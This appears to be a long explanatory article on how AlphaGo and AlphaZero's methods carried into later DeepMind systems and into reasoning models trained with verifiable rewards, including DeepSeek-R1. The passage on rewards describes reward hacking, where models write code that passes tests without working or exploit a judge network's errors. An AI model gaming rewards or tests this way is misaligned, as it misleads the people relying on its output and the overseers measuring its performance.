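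The timing also fits, because DeepMind began working on AlphaFold in 2016, the year of the match. Its December 2018 announcement said the team had been working on the system for two years. Scientific American says development began in 2018, but that was the year DeepMind unveiled the first version, as Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026) reports.

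The match may also have helped in practical ways. Fast Company Middle East suggests that DeepMind had few obvious challenges left in games after beating Go. It still went on to *StarCraft II*, but it could now spare people for other work. Silver also co-wrote the papers on the first AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2.

It's harder to know what would have happened without AlphaGo. Other groups were already applying deep neural networks to proteins. In January 2017, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago published a network that was much better than earlier methods at predicting which amino acids in a protein touch. Somebody would probably have built something like AlphaFold, though perhaps years later. The match most likely affected when DeepMind started working on proteins and how much it was willing to spend.

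### AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor is one of the best examples of what Hassabis is arguing, although his essay doesn't mention it. The system looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, including whenever they run a neural network. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind described the system in *Nature* in 2022.

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by adding some of the numbers together, multiplying the sums, and combining the results so that the unwanted parts cancel. The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so a program can split a large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and then apply it again inside each block. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications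 instead of 64.

AlphaTensor turns the search for such tricks into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array. For 4×4 matrices it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, one for each combination of an entry *a* from the first matrix, an entry *b* from the second and an entry *c* of the answer. A cell contains 1 if *a* × *b* is one of the products added to get *c*, and 0 otherwise.

Each move represents one multiplication. The player chooses three lists of weights:

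- *u* says how much of each *a* to include in the first sum.
- *v* says how much of each *b* to include in the second sum.
- *w* says how much of the product of the two sums to add to each *c*.

The move then subtracts *u* × *v* × *w* from each cell, using the weights for that cell's *a*, *b* and *c*. When every cell is zero, the moves together give a correct method of multiplying matrices, which needs one multiplication per move. Each move lowers the score by one point, so the shortest method scores highest.

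This game suits AlphaZero's method of training a network on the results of its own tree search, but DeepMind had to change the method. Each of the 48 weights in a move can be any whole number from −2 to 2, which gives more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible moves, compared with about 200 in Go. No network can assign a probability to each of that many moves, so AlphaTensor's network generates a sample of moves, and the search considers only those.

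DeepMind also found a source of practice that Go doesn't offer. Although it is hard to break an array down into a few moves, it is easy to build one by adding moves together. DeepMind did this with randomly chosen moves to create starting positions with known solutions. AlphaTensor learned from these as well as from its own games.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved its method for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, reducing the number of multiplications from 96 to 95.

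AlphaTensor clearly inherited its method from AlphaZero. It didn't inherit self-play in the strict sense, though, since there is no opponent.

DeepMind used the same approach in AlphaDev, published in 2023. Each move adds one low-level instruction to a program, and the reward depends on whether the program is correct and how fast it runs. AlphaDev found faster routines for sorting very short lists, and programmers added them to a widely used C++ library.

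### AlphaProof

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The 2025 *Nature* paper on AlphaProof lists Thomas Hubert, who had also worked on AlphaZero and AlphaTensor, as first author.

In AlphaProof's version of the game, a position is whatever remains to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short instruction such as "use induction" or "simplify this equation". Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply. AlphaProof wins when nothing remains to be proved. As in AlphaTensor, each move lowers the score by one point, which favours short proofs.

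In AlphaProof, a language model with about three billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from complete, and a tree search based on AlphaZero's explores those tactics. DeepMind had to change the search because a Go player needs only one good move each turn, while a tactic such as induction splits a proof into parts that must all be proved. The search therefore rates such a position by its hardest part, so it doesn't spend time on a proof with one easy part and one hopeless one.

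DeepMind trained AlphaProof in several stages:

1. The language model first learned from a large amount of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced several versions of many problems, about 80 million statements in all.
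4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from the attempts that succeeded.

The translations didn't have to be accurate. If the translator made a mistake and produced a false statement, AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it. This gave AlphaProof the supply of new problems, neither trivial nor impossible, that a mathematical program needs. A Go program doesn't need such a supply because it can always start another game.

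For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also kept learning after its main training. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variations on each problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and AlphaProof trained on them before returning to the original. AlphaProof therefore comes a little closer than AlphaGo to the continual learning that Sutton wants, though only on one problem at a time.

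In July 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

Hassabis mentions AlphaGeometry 2, but he treats the medal as proof that AlphaGo's methods could make advanced mathematical reasoning possible. AlphaProof, which uses those methods, solved three problems worth 21 points, one short of the 22 needed for silver, so it would have earned bronze on its own. AlphaGeometry 2 works quite differently, combining a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules.

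AlphaProof also had easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. These are good reasons not to compare its medal too closely with a student's, but they don't affect whether AlphaProof descends from AlphaGo. Hassabis's description of it is accurate, because AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's search and learns from experience as AlphaZero did, and Lean checks its proofs without error.

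### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Hassabis compares its search to AlphaGo's, but the resemblance is fairly loose.

A person starts by giving AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that attempts it, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system then repeats a cycle:

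1. It picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best of the correct ones go into the database, where they can serve as the starting point for further changes.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which programs survive. Keeping only the highest scorers could leave the system with many near-copies of one mediocre idea, so AlphaEvolve maintains variety. For example, it can develop several populations separately, or keep the best program of each length even if a program of another length scores higher.

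AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve both have one part that suggests options and another that judges them. But AlphaGo had to estimate how an unfinished game would end, while AlphaEvolve runs complete programs and measures the results. AlphaZero's network learned from its search. AlphaEvolve's language model keeps the same weights throughout, although it gets better programs to work from as the database improves.

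AlphaEvolve's closer ancestor is FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, Kohli explains that FunSearch paired a language model with an evaluator that separated brilliant insights from hallucinations. People had to give FunSearch a template with one short function for the model to fill in, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs. The underlying idea of improving programs by mutation and selection is decades older than AlphaGo.

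Hassabis calls AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications the system's "own Move 37 moment." The method works even when the entries are complex numbers (numbers with a real part and a multiple of the square root of −1). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it the system's most striking achievement, because the record for general number systems had been 49 since Strassen's work. AlphaTensor's method uses 47 multiplications but didn't break that record because it works only modulo 2.

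AlphaEvolve improved an ordinary numerical program that starts from random weights for all the multiplications and gradually adjusts them until the errors disappear. The improved program found the 48 multiplications together, whereas AlphaTensor would have chosen them one at a time. One of the changes *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes was a penalty that pushed the weights towards simple values, which makes an exact solution easier to find.

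The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, there are six levels, and (48/49)<sup>6</sup> is about 0.88, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This doesn't make it 12% faster, because it may need more additions and memory. Other known methods save far more multiplications on enormous matrices but are useless in practice.

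Researchers followed up the result within weeks. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presents an equivalent version that uses only rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions), which is useful because multiplying complex numbers takes more computation. The paper also notes in passing that someone had announced a similar result earlier, so AlphaEvolve's claim to be first is less secure than the headlines suggested.

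A 1968 method by the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd also takes 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. It relies on *x* × *y* being equal to *y* × *x*, which isn't generally true when *x* and *y* are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method is much more valuable because it also works on larger matrices split into blocks within blocks, where Winograd's fails.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. But people have to do a lot of work to define its goals, whereas the rules of Go already defined winning for AlphaGo's designers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining the goals and scores they gave AlphaEvolve, because the experiments kept revealing constraints they hadn't thought of.

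Other groups have built similar systems without DeepMind's code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison uses DeepMind's reported numbers rather than a new run of AlphaEvolve under the same conditions, so it doesn't establish which system is better. But it suggests that a good language model, a reliable evaluator and an evolutionary search are enough to get similar results without AlphaZero's training or tree search.

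Matrix multiplication is a rare case where DeepMind tried both approaches on the same problem. AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's method. Three years later, AlphaEvolve used a different one and found a result for 4×4 matrices that AlphaTensor had not. The comparison isn't fair to AlphaTensor, which didn't look for methods with complex numbers and was built before the language models that AlphaEvolve relies on. Still, DeepMind moved away from AlphaGo's method for this problem, and AlphaEvolve is far easier to apply to others.

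### The AI co-scientist

The AI co-scientist, which Google announced in February 2025, proposes scientific hypotheses. It uses several copies of Gemini, called agents, each with different instructions. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then read the literature and propose hypotheses, while others criticise the hypotheses, combine them or look for duplicates.

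A ranking agent then runs a tournament. It takes two hypotheses, simulates a debate about which is better, and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the same kind of score that DeepMind used to compare versions of AlphaGo. A win raises the rating, and a win over a highly rated hypothesis raises it more. The system focuses more on improving the highest-rated hypotheses, and the improved versions enter the tournament too. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions for later rounds.

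Google describes some of the debates as self-play, but unlike the self-play that trained AlphaGo, nothing in the tournament changes Gemini's weights. More importantly, the rules of Go determine who has won a game, while a language model picks the winners in the co-scientist's tournament. If Gemini tends to favor hypotheses that sound clever, a longer tournament may just select the cleverest-sounding one.

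Google checked the ratings against difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is some reassurance, but such questions aren't much like open research problems.

The best-known test took place at Imperial College London, where José Penadés and his colleagues study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. One type makes its own protein shell, as a virus does, but has no tail for injecting its DNA into a bacterium. Penadés's group had found, after years of work, that it gets into many different species by picking up tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria). It can then enter any bacterium that those phages can.

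The group hadn't published this when it put the question to the co-scientist in 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system returned five possible explanations within two days, ranked by priority. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the group's paper on the test, reports that the top-ranked explanation matched the group's result.

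Critics soon pointed out that part of the answer had already been published. *Google AI* (2025) quotes the writer David Gerard, who objected that the co-scientist had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's team that contained a version of the hypothesis. That paper showed these pieces of DNA steal tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explained how the DNA reached other species.

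One reply is that the system couldn't have copied the final answer. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the group had held back its results because of a pending patent, and concludes that the co-scientist could not have had access to them. That rules out a leak, but it doesn't address Gerard's point, which was about the earlier paper. Penadés himself told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

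His better reply, quoted in *Sparks of original thought*, is that the other four hypotheses all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. His group also reports in its paper that some of the suggestions opened new lines of research. A published hint about phage tails can't explain those suggestions, though they are promising ideas and not yet discoveries.

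The comparison between two days and several years is also misleading. Penadés's group had to do experiments to find out which explanation was true, and the co-scientist did none. The group also knew exactly which question to ask by the time it used the co-scientist. Hassabis's statement that the system "independently arrived at the same hypothesis" is fair if he means that the system hadn't seen the group's unpublished result, but he doesn't mention that it had seen the group's earlier work.

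A less well-known test at Stanford avoids this problem because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Gary Peltz's laboratory asked the co-scientist for drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that vorinostat, a cancer drug, looked promising in lab-grown miniature livers, while drugs aimed at targets with more support in the literature didn't reduce the scarring. Peltz wants more evidence on whether vorinostat can reverse existing fibrosis, and the drug would still have to work in patients.

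On 19 May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was making the co-scientist available to individual researchers, so there should soon be better evidence of its usefulness than a few tests that its makers helped to choose. Its usefulness doesn't affect how closely it is related to AlphaGo, with which it shares the general idea of generating options, comparing them and concentrating on the best.

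### Where Dean and Hassabis disagree

Dean counts AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaProof and AlphaChip (which arranges the components of computer chips) as specialised versions of AlphaGo's method. She doesn't think AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve inherited AlphaGo's concepts, despite their names.

She is right about AlphaFold, and Hassabis's essay doesn't really contradict her. He never says AlphaFold uses AlphaGo's algorithms, but a reader could easily get that impression because he describes both as ways of dealing with a vast number of possibilities and then says the company applied AlphaGo's approach to "many other areas".

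They do disagree about AlphaEvolve, which Hassabis lists as an application of that approach. Dean's case is stronger on the method, but she leaves out a connection to AlphaGo through AlphaTensor. Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov worked on both AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve's most famous result is on a problem that DeepMind first tackled using AlphaZero's method.

Dean may overstate AlphaChip's connection to AlphaGo. AlphaChip came from Google Brain, a separate laboratory that merged with DeepMind only in 2023, and the original version used reinforcement learning without tree search to learn to place components. If reinforcement learning alone made a system a descendant of AlphaGo, the category would include much work that began long before 2016.

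DeepMind's own descriptions are sometimes even broader. On its AlphaGo page, the company calls the victory "conclusive proof" that its neural networks could be applied to complex domains. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes AlphaFold and other science systems as applications of "machine intuition". But AlphaGo borrowed its type of network from image recognition, so in this respect AlphaFold is more like a cousin of AlphaGo than a descendant.

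AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof descend most clearly from AlphaGo. All three work on problems with exact rules, a reliable way to check answers and unlimited attempts, nearly the same features that the sceptics say made Go a special case. For proteins, DeepMind had plenty of laboratory data but no fast, exact simulator, so it trained a network on the data. For scientific hypotheses, it had neither and used a language model to evaluate them.

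This supports the sceptics on where AlphaGo's method works, but it also shows that the method works beyond games. Mathematics and programming have many problems with exact rules and a reliable way to check answers, and people didn't think of most of them as games until DeepMind turned them into games. AlphaFold is still DeepMind's most important contribution to science, and AlphaGo gave the AlphaFold team more encouragement than technique.

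| System | How it finds an answer | Method inherited from AlphaGo or AlphaZero | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | A network trained on known structures predicts the shape directly | None | Inspiration, deep neural networks, some of the same people |
| AlphaTensor | Tree search guided by a network that learns from its own games | AlphaZero's search and training, adapted to a huge number of moves | Some of the same people |
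| AlphaDev | Builds a program one instruction at a time | AlphaZero's search and training | Some of the same people |
| AlphaProof | Tree search through proof steps that Lean checks | AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning, with a language model added | Some of the same people |
| AlphaEvolve | A language model changes programs, and a scorer selects the best | None | Suggesting and scoring options, a problem and people from AlphaTensor |
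| AI co-scientist | Language models propose, debate and rank hypotheses | None | Generating and comparing options |

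## How much of AlphaGo is in Gemini and other language models

In the anniversary essay, Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models reason with "some of the techniques" DeepMind pioneered in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't name them. Gemini might use a version of AlphaGo's tree search, which would be a strong link, or it might just learn from rewards, as many unrelated systems do. Google has published little about this, but DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, has described in detail how it trained a similar model and what happened when it tried AlphaGo's search.

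### What Google has disclosed about Gemini

Google has said the most about Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini works for longer on hard problems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) attributes it to "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning". Deep Think develops several possible solutions at the same time and can combine them, whereas an ordinary reasoning model follows a single line of reasoning before it answers.

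In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs as they would a student's, but didn't examine how the system had produced them.

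Hassabis calls the gold-medal system's approach "inspired by AlphaGo". The system had no formal checker while it worked, whereas AlphaProof, a year earlier, had used Lean to check every step. In that respect, the newer system was less like AlphaGo than AlphaProof was.

Luong and Lockhart don't mention AlphaGo. They credit parallel thinking and "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that use data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, but they don't describe the techniques further. They also gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints about the Olympiad. This help may not have mattered much, since a DeepMind researcher said, according to The Decoder, that a Deep Think system without the Olympiad material could reach the same score. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5%, compared with 83% for the gold-medal version.

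Some of AlphaGo's authors also helped with the Olympiad system. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, was a key contributor. Luong and Lockhart thank Koray Kavukcuoglu and Timothy Lillicrap for their support and advice.

By Google's account, the method Gemini used at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025 was closer to AlphaGo's search. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that several Gemini agents each proposed a program, ran it against tests, and then revised their work based on all the attempts. Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one about piping liquid into reservoirs that none of the 139 university teams solved. Its result would have placed it second among those teams.

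As in AlphaGo, the results of earlier attempts influenced what the system tried next. But the agents tested complete programs, while AlphaGo estimated the value of unfinished games, so the method resembles AlphaEvolve at least as much as it resembles AlphaGo.

Google announced its current model on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google had earlier called Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", as 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict existing material. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as the material used for the previous generation. Reinforcement learning, where any influence from AlphaGo would mainly be, came afterwards.

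### How a language model learns from verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes by checking a model's answer. In the simplest form, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a programming problem, the checker runs the code on a set of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the method's main advantage over training with human feedback is that nobody has to rate the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made verifiable rewards central to the field.

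*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its model of that name, gives the procedure in full. The company began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model fresh from pre-training, and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, with its working first and then an answer.
2. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer, and separately for using the required layout.
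3. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for all 16 attempts at that problem.
4. It makes every word of the better attempts slightly more probable and every word of the worse ones slightly less probable.

The comparison in step 3 is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary). Without the reward for layout, a group with 4 correct attempts out of 16 has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

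Reasoning models most resemble the part of AlphaGo's training in which DeepMind improved the policy network by self-play. DeepMind didn't invent the method it used, REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, and the resulting network didn't guide AlphaGo's search for moves.

DeepSeek called the first model it trained this way R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, roughly as many as the games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had deliberately shown it no worked examples by humans before this training, in case human habits kept it from finding better methods. AlphaGo Zero is the obvious precedent for this choice.

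R1-Zero's answers also grew longer and included more checking and more changes of approach. DeepSeek describes an "aha moment", when an intermediate version wrote "wait" in the middle of a solution and went back over its algebra. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than it looks, because Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning. They also found a flaw in the training formula that favoured long wrong answers over short wrong ones, which may explain some of the extra length.

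R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and was poor at ordinary conversation. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of example solutions in a more natural style, further supervised training, and rewards from networks trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The AIME score hardly changed, reaching 79.8%, and the score on a Chinese olympiad test fell from 88.1% to 78.8%. This human guidance helped most on tasks where no program could check the answer, and the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

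### AlphaGo and reasoning models, part by part

| Part | AlphaGo and its successors | Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games; AlphaGo Zero used none | Pre-training on trillions of words |
| Reward | The rules determine who won | A program checks the answer, if the problem allows it |
| Self-play | Supplies an endless series of games | Uncommon; people usually supply the problems |
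| Value estimate | A network judges unfinished games | Often none during training |
| Search before answering | A separate tree search | Long written working, sometimes several lines in parallel |

Human data makes the biggest difference. Despite the "Zero" in its name, R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek first tried the same reinforcement learning on two smaller models, but their answers became longer and more repetitive without getting meaningfully better.

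Size can't be the whole explanation. One of the models that failed had 7 billion weights, but DeepSeek later succeeded in training Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model of the same size. After that training, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version that its makers had trained conventionally to follow instructions. Pre-training probably has to teach a model enough mathematics to solve some problems occasionally, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reward. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1, so it couldn't have learned to reason by imitating o1's published answers.

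Rewards are also less dependable outside Go. A Go program is rewarded for winning, which is the actual goal, but a model rewarded for passing tests can write code that passes them without really working. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning problems because the model would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. This remains a concern for current models, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Many useful tasks have no checkable answer, which *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability".

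DeepSeek's method, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for this kind of training, replaces AlphaGo's value network with the average score of the 16 attempts. That average shows how hard a problem is for the model, but not which step of an attempt went wrong. DeepSeek also tried a network that scored each step, but found limited benefit for the extra computation. Steps were hard to define and to check, and the model could easily exploit the scores.

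DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's tree search as well. It had the model divide its answers into smaller parts and used a Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value network, to explore different continuations. It then trained the model and the value network on the answers the search found, hoping each round would improve the next, as had happened with AlphaGo Zero.

DeepSeek's search struggled because a language model has far more options at each step than a Go player. Go offers about 200 moves at a time, while DeepSeek's model chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so two moves give about 40,000 sequences and two tokens give about 16 billion. The model would rule out most of those as nonsense, but far too many sensible continuations would remain. DeepSeek limited how many the search could try at each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

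The other problem was that the value network was hard to train well enough to guide the search. A half-finished argument is probably harder to judge than a half-finished game of Go, because the next sentence may show that a promising idea fails, or correct an earlier mistake. DeepSeek found that tree search could still improve answers when it used a value network trained beforehand, but the company couldn't get the cycle of repeated improvement to work. It says this doesn't prove the approach is impossible. AlphaProof made the cycle work in Lean, where the steps are well defined.

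Reasoning models do resemble AlphaGo in computing more before they settle on an output. DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of working on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Longer working is much more effective than repeated guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 9.3% of AIME problems in a single attempt and only 13.4% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model can go back to an earlier mistake within one long solution but can't build on one separate attempt in another. This supports the view that written working serves some of the same purpose as AlphaGo's search.

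However, unlike AlphaGo's moves, which always followed from its search, a language model's answers don't always follow from its working. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures this by cutting the working short at various points and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model didn't need the rest of the working. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make models rely on their working, and tests additional rewards for working that affects the answer. Thore Graepel's complaint that models make up their explanations afterwards is therefore partly right, though some working clearly helps.

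Deep Think's parallel lines of reasoning are also more similar to other methods than to AlphaGo. The Decoder compares them to self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, and to Tree of Thoughts, which branches at intermediate steps and evaluates the branches. Tree of Thoughts is much like AlphaGo's search, but self-consistency doesn't involve a search. It's unclear from Google's descriptions which of the two Deep Think resembles more.

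AlphaGo inspired at least one person who worked on reasoning models outside Google. Noam Brown, known for his poker programs, joined OpenAI in 2023 and later helped develop o1. When he joined, he said that search had raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from about 3,000 to 5,200, and that he wanted to find a general method that would bring a similar gain. OpenAI found one, and as far as outsiders can tell, it doesn't copy AlphaGo's tree search.

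### Does the training add abilities?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may just have become more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers try to tell which with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on the AIME.

Suppose a test has three problems. Before training, a model has a 50% chance of solving the easiest in one attempt, a 10% chance with the next and a 2% chance with the hardest. After training, the chances are 95%, 60% and zero. (These numbers are invented.)

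| Attempts at each problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 52% |
| 10 | 61% | 67% |
| 100 | 96% | 67% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve the hardest problem. This can happen because training concentrates the model on approaches that usually work, so it stops producing the unusual one that the hardest problem requires.

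Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models, which had not had the reinforcement learning, caught up and often overtook them. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model could gain new ways of reasoning from distillation, in which it learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

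Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can work better than reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's experiments, a model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on the AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after DeepSeek trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1. DeepMind found the opposite in Go, where learning from experience worked better than imitation.

A model can raise its pass@k score by guessing. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most of them, so guessing doesn't explain the whole result.

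A deeper objection is that "the base model could already do it" may mean very little if the model needs many attempts. AlphaGo's human-trained network gave Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a program that drew its moves from that network would have less than a 10% chance of playing the move once in 1,000 attempts. The full AlphaGo played it, and most people would call that a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is also of little use unless something can pick out the correct solution.

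A month after that study, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The model had to stay close to an earlier copy of itself, which they periodically replaced to keep the training from stalling. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had.

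The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, especially on logic puzzles. On some mathematics tests, where it was already good, the ProRL team saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. A model may fail every puzzle of one type simply because it has never seen that type, so the puzzle gains don't necessarily show that it learned to reason better in general. Learning to solve one type of puzzle is a new skill, but a smaller one.

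*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the two results. Researchers usually can't tell what a model saw in pre-training, so this team trained its own models from scratch on artificial problems. Reinforcement learning produced real gains, even when models were allowed 128 attempts at each problem, but only if pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but just within the model's reach.

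Problems that are too hard don't help train a model because it never earns a reward on them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems are also the ones that most require new ways of reasoning. It argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can take a model beyond what its base version could do.

Standard reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable, but longer training on well-chosen problems can probably add abilities too. The published comparisons mainly use models far smaller than the best current ones, so we can't tell from them how much the leading laboratories gain. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning can't lead to anything new. But nobody has published how often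 the base versions of those systems would have found the same proofs.

### Self-play for language models

Self-play automatically gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent about as strong as itself, so it could always win some games and lose others. Language models usually train on problems that people have collected, and they eventually run out of problems of suitable difficulty. Several groups have therefore tried to get models to produce their own.

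In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained one model to both invent and solve programming puzzles. For example, the model might write a short program and then predict what it would print, and a computer would run the program to check the answer. The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle it always or never solved. Otherwise, harder puzzles earned a larger reward. This training raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on mathematics tests by about 15 points, although all the puzzles were about code.

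This is real self-play in the most important sense, because the problems adapt to the learner. But the model had already been pre-trained on text and code, so "zero" again means that the later stage used no human examples.

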